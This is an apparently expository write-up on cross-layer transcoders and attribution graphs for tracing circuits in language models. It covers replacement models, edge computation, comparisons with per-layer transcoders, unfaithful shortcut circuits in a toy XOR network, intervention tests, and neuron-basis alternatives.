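|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | about 3 billion | 11.5% | 88 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | about 16 billion | 21.7% | 235 |

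L0 counts active latents in the whole model. The 18-layer model has no MLP in its first layer, so 88 active latents average about five per layer over the other 17 layers.

### The replacement model

A trained CLT can replace the model's MLPs as the model runs. At each layer, it reads the residual stream and computes that layer's latents. It then replaces the MLP's output with the sum of what these latents and those from all earlier layers write to that layer. Attention works as usual. Ameisen and colleagues call the result a replacement model.

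"Circuit Tracing" tested how often the replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) replaces the MLPs, has the same most likely next token as the original model. The prompts were random snippets of varied text for which the original model predicts the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which removes trivial cases. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the two models agreed on 50% of the prompts. Agreement was higher with larger CLTs than with smaller ones, and higher with CLTs than with per-layer transcoders.

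Compounding errors help explain why agreement is limited to half of the prompts when the CLT's reconstruction error is only 11.5%. That error was measured with the original model's activations as input at every layer. In the replacement model, an error at layer 3 changes the input to the latents at layer 4, and so on through the last layer. The CLT was not trained on such altered activations.

### Correcting the errors for one prompt

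A model that gives the wrong answer half the time is a poor basis for explaining the original, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model that corrects the errors for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, the numbers it divides the stream by in each normalisation step, and the CLT's error at every layer and token position. The local replacement model uses the recorded attention patterns and divisors and adds each error back as a constant. If an MLP's output is (3, 1) and the CLT predicts (2.5, 1.2), the constant is (0.5, −0.2).

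By construction, the local replacement model has exactly the same activations and output as the original on this prompt, but this does not show that it computes them by the same steps. If an earlier latent is changed, the recorded constants stay the same, while the CLT's true errors would probably change. Ameisen and colleagues compare the method to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate away from it. They use perturbation tests to check how far the local replacement model departs from the original.

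Freezing the attention patterns and normalisation divisors also makes the effect of one latent on another linear. Normally, MLPs, the softmax that sets attention weights, and normalisation can all introduce nonlinearity between two latents. The CLT and the error constants replace the MLPs, and the frozen values turn attention and normalisation into fixed multiplications.

Freezing the normalisation divisor makes the normalised stream change in proportion to what a latent adds. For example, a stream of (3, 4) has length 5 and normalises to (0.6, 0.8). If an earlier latent adds 3 to the first coordinate, the stream becomes (6, 4), which has length 7.2 and normalises to (0.83, 0.55). The second coordinate falls although nothing wrote to it. With the divisor frozen at 5, the result is (1.2, 0.8), so only the first coordinate changes.

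### Computing an edge

An attribution graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the errors and the most likely next tokens. The edge from latent $s$ to latent $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = z_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(d_s^{\ell}\big)^{\top} J_{\ell \to t}\; e_t$$

Here $z_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s^\ell$ is its decoder vector for layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. The source reads from layer $\ell_s$ and the target reads from layer $\ell_t$. The matrix $J_{\ell \to t}$ maps layer $\ell$'s MLP output to the target's input, with attention and normalisation frozen. It sums over all paths through the residual stream and attention heads that don't pass through another MLP.

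Suppose a latent reads from layer 3, has an activation of 2, and writes to layers 3 and 4 with decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0.5, 1). The target's encoder vector is (0.4, 0.3), so its dot products with the two decoder vectors are 0.4 and 0.5. For the table, we leave out normalisation and assume that the attention head copies the stream unchanged, with an attention weight of 0.5.

| Target | From layer 3 | From layer 4 | Edge |
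|---|---|---|---|
| Reads layer 6, same token | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Reads layer 4, same token | 0.8 | – | 0.8 |
| Reads layer 6, later token, through a head in layer 5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Reads layer 6, later token, through a head in layer 4 | 0.4 | – | 0.4 |

An attention head in layer 4 and a target that reads layer 4 both take their input before that layer's MLP, so neither receives the second write.

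If the target in the first row also gets 0.7 from a token's embedding and 0.5 from an error node, its input before the threshold is 3, and the source accounts for 60% of it. The edge combines everything the source wrote before the target's layer, so it does not show how much came from each layer.

Finding all the edges into one node takes a single backward pass through the frozen model, so the computation needed for a graph grows in proportion to the number of active latents.

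### From a full graph to a readable one

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important nodes, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge weight and scale the weights into each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edge weights, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. Keeping the nodes that carry about 80% of the influence typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, and pruning the edges in a similar way leaves about one in 500.

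They then group latents with similar roles by hand. In one example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one from each of the last three words of the name. Latents for "Digital" lead to latents that promote a D in the right place, "Analytics" and "Group" do the same for A and G, and all three paths lead to latents that promote "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect it mostly affects where the model attends, which the graph leaves out because attention is frozen.

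Graphs for addition contain an intermediate step because no latent could recognise a sum directly from the two numbers. If a latent's input is one contribution from each number, its inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 add up to the same total as its inputs for 1+3 and 2+4. A latent for "the sum is 5" that is active on both 1+4 and 2+3 must therefore also be active on at least one of 1+3 and 2+4, which sum to 4 and 6. The model first has to look up particular pairs and then combine the results. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36+59, latents for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 lead to latents for sums ending in 5, while a separate path estimates the rough size of the answer.

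As with per-layer transcoders, part of each edge is the same for every prompt. In the first row of the table, the two decoder vectors together have a dot product of 0.9 with the encoder vector, whatever the source's activation. Drawing one circuit for all prompts from these fixed weights alone is unreliable, because millions of latents share the residual stream and many unrelated ones have large dot products by accident. In a sample of about 150 million tokens, Ameisen and colleagues found that many pairs with extremely large positive weights were never active together. Multiplying the weights by how strongly two latents are active together revealed many more sensible connections, though the ranking then depended heavily on these coactivation statistics. Restricting the analysis to latents active on addition problems also worked well.

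### How much better than per-layer transcoders?

The same method works with a separate transcoder for each layer. Ameisen and colleagues compare the two on the 18-layer model, with 10 million latents in total for each:

| Measure | CLT | Per-layer transcoders | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 | One prompt, an analogy about capital cities |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 | One prompt, with "telephone" as the next word |
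| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 | The same "telephone" prompt |

Each of these figures comes from a graph for a single prompt, and the average path length is an average over the paths in that graph. The researchers give these graphs as illustrations, so the exact differences may not be typical. They also averaged the measures over 260 prompts and plotted the results. For the replacement and completeness scores, they describe the move from per-layer transcoders to CLTs as the biggest improvement in method, while adding more latents brought large but diminishing returns.

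The two scores measure how much of a graph consists of latents instead of errors. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path that reaches one cannot be traced further. The replacement score is the share of the output's influence that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens. The completeness score is the average share of a node's immediate input that doesn't come from errors, with more weight on influential nodes. If an output gets 70% of its input from a latent and 30% from errors, and the latent gets half of its own input from tokens and half from errors, the replacement score is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, while the completeness score is between 0.5 and 0.7.

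This helps explain why the two dictionaries can have similar completeness scores but very different replacement scores. If 80% of the influence survives each step, 60% is left after 2.3 steps, while at 78% per step, 40% is left after 3.7 steps. These figures are close to the reported scores of 0.61 and 0.37, but the match is partly luck because the path lengths come from a different prompt. Much of the CLT's advantage probably comes from having fewer steps at which influence can be lost.

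The shorter paths come largely from features that several layers amplify. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from per-layer transcoders has a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. The CLT replaces them with latents at layer 1. This also makes tracing more reliable, because one missing latent in a chain of seven would cut off everything before it. However, the collapsed graph can leave out steps in the model's actual computation.

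Other groups have found a smaller advantage. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a joint post by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) compared CLTs with per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small. They gave the per-layer transcoders four times as many latents to match the number of weights. Across 260 prompts, CLTs generally had higher replacement scores for the same number of active latents, but per-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse. McDougall and colleagues also found that CLTs needed fewer latents to account for a given share of the influence in Gemma 3 1B, but they showed this for only one prompt.

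### What a CLT costs

CLTs have the same decoder structure as weakly causal crosscoders, so a latent in a 17-layer CLT has on average five times as many weights as one in a per-layer transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million latents for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU. Training one with 5 million latents for the 9-billion-parameter model, on three times as much text, would take about 3,800 hours. In their setup, each processor also sends many times more data to the others than it would for per-layer transcoders, so communication can become the bottleneck.

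CLTs need far fewer latents than per-layer transcoders to reach the same quality, which makes up for the extra compute each latent requires. With equal training compute, Ameisen and colleagues found CLTs better on some measures and about as good on others. They consider CLTs worth the effort but say that per-layer transcoders, or even the model's own neurons, can still give useful results with the rest of the method unchanged. They also expect better methods than CLTs to appear.

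Later work supports the view that per-layer transcoders remain usable. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses them, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses them to trace how Gemma 3 4B processes images and text together. In the second paper, human experts derived the final circuits from the graphs.

An alternative that needs fewer weights is to add a linear shortcut from each MLP's input to its predicted output. An early latent's output then passes through the shortcuts of later layers, which in effect gives the latent decoder vectors there without adding weights for each latent. The evidence on these skip transcoders is mixed. On GPT-2 small, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that the shortcuts lowered reconstruction error but did not improve replacement scores, possibly because they also pass on errors from earlier layers. They saw some benefit on a 1-billion-parameter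 Llama model. McDougall and colleagues found that shortcuts improved the reconstructions of both transcoders and CLTs, as well as the graphs for their one example prompt.

### Open tools and released CLTs

Anthropic published its interface for viewing graphs but not its CLTs, so other researchers needed their own. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presented an open-source library of the same name that computes, prunes and displays attribution graphs and lets users test them by changing latents. It works with CLTs and per-layer transcoders, on models with up to 14 billion parameters. To save GPU memory, it keeps the decoder weights on disk and loads them only when needed. Users can also create graphs for some models on the Neuronpedia website without writing code. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reported that users had made more than 7,000 graphs there by August 2025.

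One of the library's examples reproduces a result from Anthropic's work. Gemma 2 2B correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. A graph from a CLT with 2.5 million latents includes latents for Texas on the path from "Dallas" to "Austin". When Hanna and colleagues suppressed these latents and activated ones for California, the model's most likely answer changed to Sacramento.

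The library does not train dictionaries. In August 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced a set of open CLTs and code for training new ones. CLT-Forge followed in March 2026 and combines training, automatic descriptions of latents, graphs from circuit-tracer and a visual interface. Draye and colleagues used it to train a CLT on Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. With 65,536 latents in each of 16 layers, the CLT has about 20 billion weights, far more than the model itself. Compression reduced the storage needed for the training activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4. Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. These scores are higher than those in Anthropic's example, but they are not directly comparable because the models and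 prompts differ.

Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2 in December. Its CLTs, unlike its crosscoders, cover only the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues trained the CLTs with about 256,000 or 512,000 latents, with and without shortcuts. The larger models have transcoders for every layer instead.

In November 2026, Zhuo and colleagues released their CLT for the much larger Qwen3-8B. They had compared its rule for choosing active latents with several others, all with 32,768 latents per layer. The scores are averages over 100 prompts:

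| Rule for active latents | Active per token | Unexplained variance | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Top 10 in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Top 360 across all layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The last rule does best because some layers are much harder to predict than others. With ten active latents per layer, the CLT leaves more than 40% of the variance unexplained in layers 15 to 19, but less than 4% in the last layer. Ranking all latents together gives about 14 active latents to layer 16 and fewer than one to the last layer, where latents from earlier layers already predict part of the output. Reconstruction improves in 27 layers and gets worse in the last nine.

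JumpReLU may have performed poorly partly because it is hard to train. In this comparison, 41% of its latents were dead, compared with about 3% for the other two rules. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that JumpReLU was the best choice for their CLTs on GPT-2 small, but they also needed to tune it more carefully. They recommend training a CLT with five to ten times as many active latents as the final graph should have, then pruning the excess.

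Zhuo and colleagues also found that doubling the number of latents in a CLT reduced the unexplained variance by about 11%, and doubling the number of active latents reduced it by about 9%. At that rate, halving the unexplained variance would take roughly 80 times as many latents. They could not train a larger CLT because of the compute required.

None of these CLTs replaces attention, but the OpenMOSS team's complete replacement models do. Their graphs on Neuronpedia list the query-key pairs and individual latents that contribute most to where a Lorsa latent attends.

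## Where cross-layer transcoders misreport the model's computation

The arrows in a CLT's attribution graph always run forward through the model, but the model may take different steps between the two ends of an arrow than the graph shows. A described circuit is faithful if it uses the same intermediate steps as the model. A CLT's circuits can be unfaithful even if it predicts every MLP output correctly, because training rewards only accurate predictions and few active latents.

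Ameisen and colleagues found a possible case of misreporting in the Copenhagen prompt, where their CLT replaced a chain of seven Copenhagen latents with latents at layer 1. In the graph from per-layer transcoders, the Copenhagen latents also activate a latent for Denmark, and the Copenhagen and Denmark latents then strengthen each other from layer to layer. The CLT's graph doesn't show this interaction, so it is unfaithful if the interaction happens in the model and not just in the per-layer transcoders.

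The two graphs imply different results for an intervention. If later layers only amplify Copenhagen, removing Denmark halfway through the model should not weaken Copenhagen. If the two concepts reinforce each other, Copenhagen should weaken.

### A network with a known circuit

Nobody knows the model's true circuit for Copenhagen. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, therefore tests CLTs on a tiny network whose weights the researchers set by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. Each input is +1 or −1, and the network has two MLP layers and no attention. The first layer has four neurons:

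$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. The second layer has one neuron, which is active only if both pairs differ:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

The researchers trained a CLT with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly without activating any latents in the second layer. Eight latents in the first layer produced these outputs, acting roughly as a lookup table. Four of them corresponded to the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and they wrote the intermediate and final values directly. The other four detected that one of the XORs was false and cancelled that XOR's intermediate values.

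In a simplified version, one step can replace two. The latent $\text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$ is 1 for the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 for the other 15. Four latents like this, one for each true input, can compute i directly from a, b, c and d. A CLT allows first-layer latents to write to the second layer's output, so it doesn't need any second-layer latents.

The shortcut agrees with the network on all 16 inputs, but not elsewhere:

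| Case | i in the network | i from the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Input (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| Input (1, −1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Input (1, −1, 1, −1), first MLP's output removed | 0 | 1 |
| Input (2, −1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |

The third row matters most for circuits. The second neuron depends on the first layer's output, and the researchers confirmed that the network fails when this connection is broken. Someone relying on the CLT would expect i to survive the break.

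A critic suggested the test in the last row, wanting to see the CLT fail on inputs other than +1 and −1. For this critic, an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. Lange, one of the researchers, liked the test but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement, since two models could multiply every pair of numbers correctly by different methods. Another critic asked whether the missing step matters if a single layer could have computed the same function. Lange replied that a CLT is supposed to explain how the original model solved the task, and this model used two steps.

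A per-layer transcoder also reconstructed the network perfectly, and it did learn the second step. Its second-layer latents read only e, f, g and h. They could have read a, b, c and d instead, since those are still in the residual stream at that point.

### Why training favours the shortcut

The CLT's sparsity penalty also favours the shortcut, because it is lower for one latent that writes to several layers than for a separate latent for each layer. On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), a faithful dictionary needs three active latents, for e, g and i. If each has an activation and a decoder norm of 1, and the constant inside the tanh is 1, their total penalty is 3 × 0.76 = 2.28. A single shortcut latent with activation 1 that writes all three values has a concatenated decoder norm of √3 ≈ 1.73, so its penalty is tanh(1.73) ≈ 0.94.

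Writing equally to four layers counts as 2 under the joined norm but 4 when the layers' norms are summed, so the researchers think summing the norms is the most promising change to try first.

Summing the norms may not help much on its own, however, because the tanh levels off at 1. For the latent that writes to four layers, the sum raises the penalty only from 0.96 to 0.999, still far below the penalty for four separate latents. This would explain why someone who trained CLTs on Qwen 3 models with summed norms informally reported little difference in how active latents were spread over the layers. The decoder norms also varied more, which made the constant inside the tanh harder to set. CLTs that keep a fixed number of latents active don't penalize decoder norms, so they don't penalize extra decoder vectors either.

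A CLT's limited number of latents restricts how much it can collapse, because shallow networks often need many more units than deep ones to compute the same function. Thirty-two latents per layer are plenty for 16 inputs, but a language model handles far too many combinations to list. The researchers accept that this may force a CLT to keep more of the intermediate steps, but they still expect some collapse because a latent that is already active can write to extra layers with little added penalty.

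They also suggest letting each latent write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model with a window of five layers, this would need about 400 decoder matrices instead of 3,240. Latents in the first layers could then no longer write directly to the last layers. But the transcoder would still misreport the XOR network's computation, because the network's two steps are in neighbouring layers.

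### Early layers in GPT-2 and Gemma 2

If CLTs collapse computation in real models too, a disproportionate share of their active latents should be in the early layers. To test this, the researchers trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on 100 million tokens from GPT-2 small, with 10,000 latents per layer and an average of about 12 to 15 active. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. The per-layer transcoders, trained jointly with the same kind of loss, had similar numbers of active latents at every layer, so the difference comes from the CLT's design and not from the activations alone.

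A faithful CLT could show the same imbalance, though, because one early latent is meant to replace the separate latents of all the layers that amplify a feature. The count of active latents therefore doesn't show whether the CLT has merged latents in this way or skipped a step of the model's computation.

The second test used attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B on 60 prompts, split equally among memorised passages, prompts written for the test, and ordinary sentences from the internet. For each graph, the researchers added up the positive edge weights from latents in the first layer, then the first two layers, and so on, and divided each sum by the total contribution to the most likely next token. This share rose roughly in proportion to depth with per-layer transcoders, but with the CLT nearly all of the contribution came from layers 0 and 1.

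The difference is striking, but this comparison is less controlled than the one on GPT-2. The CLT came from Hanna and Piotrowski's open release and the transcoders from Google's Gemma Scope, so their training also differed. The true share for Gemma is unknown.

### Two explanations of a memorised licence

The disagreement affects what a researcher would conclude about a model. The MIT licence, a standard text attached to open-source software, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with near certainty. It might rely only on having memorised the sentence, or it might also use general knowledge of grammar and legal language.

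In the per-layer transcoders, one group of latents at the word "or" promotes forms of "sell", such as "sold" and "selling". Another group responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes verbs in that form. Together they favour "sell". Some direct connections from words specific to the licence may add a memorised component.

The CLT also has latents that promote forms of "sell", but most of their input comes from latents in layers 0 and 1, which identify particular tokens or are active almost everywhere. Its graph makes the computation look like pure memorisation. The researchers found no counterpart in the CLT to the latents for lists of present-tense verbs.

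They then tested whether those latents were just an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. The latents were active at the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists, and in none of 20 control prompts. Reversing them with a factor of −0.7 changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". The same intervention on an invented licence produced words like "publishing" and "printing". The model evidently responds to this direction outside the memorised text, so a circuit that attributes everything to memorisation is probably incomplete.

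One critic observed that the CLT may have missed a latent in this case. That would be a smaller problem than a general tendency to skip steps, but one example cannot show which occurred. The researchers also acknowledge that Gemma may really use a shallow lookup here, in which case the per-layer transcoders would be adding false structure.

### Per-layer transcoders can memorise too

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how a per-layer transcoder can invent a mechanism. The model is a single layer that takes the absolute value of each of its inputs, using two neurons for each:

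$$y_j = \text{ReLU}(x_j) + \text{ReLU}(-x_j)$$

The transcoder learned almost exactly these neurons when trained on random sparse inputs. Olah then repeated one point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, so that it made up 5% of the data. The transcoder gained a latent that detects $p$ and outputs $p$, and its latents for the first three inputs shifted so that they no longer activated on $p$. The original layer does not treat $p$ specially, so the transcoder had memorised a point that the model had not.

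The incentive is the same as in the XOR network, with one active latent replacing three. Olah found that memorisation depended on how often the point recurred multiplied by how strongly training penalised active latents.

Suppose the new latent is $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$. On $p$ it is 1, and it writes the correct output (1, 1, 1). If the first input falls to 0.9, the true output is (0.9, 1, 1), but the latent falls to 0.9 and writes (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). An attribution graph would attribute each output to all three inputs, although only one of them affects it.

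This also makes the MIT licence example harder to interpret. The licence text appears in many software repositories, so either dictionary might memorise it even if the model has not. A latent for the licence is therefore weak evidence that the model has memorised it.

Olah argues that a per-layer transcoder can diverge only so far from the model's computation, because it has to match the model's real activations after every step. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that must have the same contents in memory after each operation are probably the same algorithm. A per-layer transcoder can still memorise within a layer, but it cannot use a latent in one layer to produce another layer's output. CLTs relax this constraint. They also have to match every MLP's output, but a latent at layer 1 can supply the output of layer 5 without using anything that happened in between.

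Olah's proposed remedy is to match Jacobians as well as outputs. A layer's Jacobian lists how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Near $p$, the model's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the memorising latent connects each of the first three inputs to all three outputs. Comparing full Jacobians would be very expensive, so the method nudges both layers in the same random direction $v$ and penalises the difference in their responses:

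$$\mathbb{E}_v\,\big\|J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\,v\big\|^2$$

In the toy model, Jacobian matching removed the memorising latent, although some other latents remained slightly off. Olah warns that a transcoder might learn to imitate the Jacobian with latents that have large weights but are barely active. A perfect match may not be desirable in a model with superposition. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also serve other features, the Jacobian contains one large component for the feature and nine small ones that a good transcoder should ignore.

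The same penalty could in principle detect the collapse in the XOR network. When both pairs differ, the second neuron responds to small changes in the first layer's output, but the CLT would not, because it has no active latent that reads this output. However, the penalty would also apply to a CLT latent that correctly merges several amplifying layers, since each of those layers responds to its own input. The penalty might therefore make a CLT more like a set of per-layer transcoders.

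### Removing a latent without counting it twice

Since neither kind of dictionary guarantees faithfulness, researchers have to test their graphs by intervening on the model. Removing a CLT latent carries the same risk of double counting as removing an acausal one. Suppose a latent writes 1 to the MLP outputs of layers 2 and 3, and the layer-3 MLP writes its 1 only because it reads what layer 2 wrote:

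| Method | Layer 2 output | Layer 3 output |
|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 1 | 1 |
| Subtract at each layer during the run | 0 | −1 |
| Constrained patching | 0 | 0 |

Ameisen and colleagues mostly use constrained patching. They run the model normally and record its MLP outputs. They then choose a range of layers, subtract the latent's contribution from the recorded outputs, and hold the MLP outputs in that range at the resulting values. Later layers run as usual, except that attention patterns stay fixed throughout.

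However, the MLPs in the range cannot respond to the change. If the range includes every layer, all MLP outputs are fixed and the test cannot show how the model would react. If the range is too short, the test misses part of what the latent writes. In the acronym example from the 18-layer model, the latents for "Analytics" act mainly through latents at layer 13 and later that promote parts of "DAG". Extending the range beyond layer 13 freezes some of those steps, so the effect should shrink. Ameisen and colleagues typically try several ranges and report the one with the largest effect, which makes the tests more lenient.

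An alternative, iterative patching, recalculates the latents within the range of patched layers after each change. This captures knock-on effects, but errors build up because the method repeatedly encodes and decodes the activations. Because it uses the cross-layer transcoder to calculate those effects, it is also a less independent check on the transcoder.

Constrained patching is also a weak test of direct edges. If the patched range extends to the layer that latent B reads, removing latent A changes B's input by exactly the weight of the edge from A to B, regardless of how the model would have responded. Ameisen and colleagues point out that direct edges are therefore almost certain to pass the test. The informative tests are of longer chains, such as whether removing A also weakens C when A excites B and B excites C.

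In the XOR network, such a test could confirm the false circuit. On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), removing the shortcut latent from both layers sets i to 0, as the CLT predicts, because the intervention overwrites the second neuron's output. If the intervention removes only what the latent writes to the first layer, the CLT predicts that i will stay at 1, but the real second neuron loses its input and i falls to 0. A better test for a skipped step is therefore to change the early layer alone and let the later ones run.

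### How well the graphs predict interventions

Many individual circuits hold up reasonably well when tested. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36+59, suppressing the latents for a number ending in 6 weakened the path for the last digit but left the rough size of the answer mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 should give 92, since 6+6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

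In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues removed the latents in the graphs for 20 prompts one at a time and measured the change in downstream latents. They compared these changes with the influence the graph assigns to each pair along all paths. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph orders all pairs correctly. A latent's total influence on the output also predicted the effect of removing it better than its direct edges or its activation did.

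The 0.72 is encouraging, but some of it probably comes from direct edges that were almost certain to agree. The comparison also ignores the sign of each effect, and the ranking can be correct even when the estimated sizes of the effects are far off.

A stricter test compares the whole local replacement model with the original. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the activations of both, then measured how the activations shifted at each later layer. One layer later, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, which is the error expected for two vectors of equal length with that cosine similarity.

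The discrepancies grew substantially over further layers. The directions of the shifts gradually became less similar, and their sizes sometimes diverged drastically. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the local replacement model keeps the normalisation divisors fixed, while the original model rescales its activations after a change. Larger CLTs reconstruct the original activations better, but they predicted the directions of the shifts slightly worse and their sizes considerably worse.

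Per-layer transcoders had similar cosine similarities. Their squared error was lower one layer after the change, but in the largest dictionaries the error grew slightly faster over several layers. This is roughly what to expect if they follow each step more closely but need more steps to get through the model.

Intervening on latents in the graph also cannot reveal everything the graph leaves out. Some behaviour depends on latents that are inactive because others suppress them. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, latents for familiar names suppress latents for being unable to answer, and researchers had to compare prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the invented Michael Batkin to find this. Error nodes can also hide the source of a behaviour. When a request for malware used scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so researchers could not tell from the graph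 what had triggered the model's refusal.

### Going back to neurons

Tracing circuits through the model's own MLP neurons avoids the errors caused by steps that a dictionary invents or leaves out. Ameisen and colleagues used neurons as a baseline, setting weak activations to zero, and found that both kinds of transcoder did much better on reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, later found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, and built a gradient-based method for tracing circuits through them.

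In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model whose MLP units are grouped into "experts", only some of which process each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the selected experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one main role. Tigges and colleagues argue that researchers can therefore study the model directly instead of through a learned proxy.

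The remaining 7.8% is still 320 neurons per layer, not counting an expert that is always active. By comparison, the CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained for Qwen3-8B averages ten active latents per layer, though it reproduces the model much less accurately. The number of neurons needed also grows with model size. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold.

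Two posts from Anthropic's fellowship programme in November 2026 suggest that neurons may also be easier to follow across layers than researchers had assumed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the Gospel writer and the password-cracking program John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the meaning stayed roughly the same across most of the model.

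This weakens one reason for training cross-layer dictionaries, that a feature's direction seems to drift from layer to layer. It does not necessarily contradict the drift that Lindsey and colleagues observed in crosscoders, because later MLPs could cause that drift by adding other vectors that usually accompany the feature.

However, using neurons makes the graphs cluttered again. If seven layers amplify Copenhagen, a neuron graph has to include neurons from all seven. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. Gradients can still give wrong estimates of neurons' effects when several inputs are needed together. Learned dictionaries should therefore make circuits simpler than neuron graphs of the same behaviour, and neurons can help check which steps the dictionaries have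 left out.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from decomposing entire models as its main goal. According to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team now concentrates more on research that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not put into words. Neurons may be useful for some of this work because they need no additional training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. The neurons also generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.
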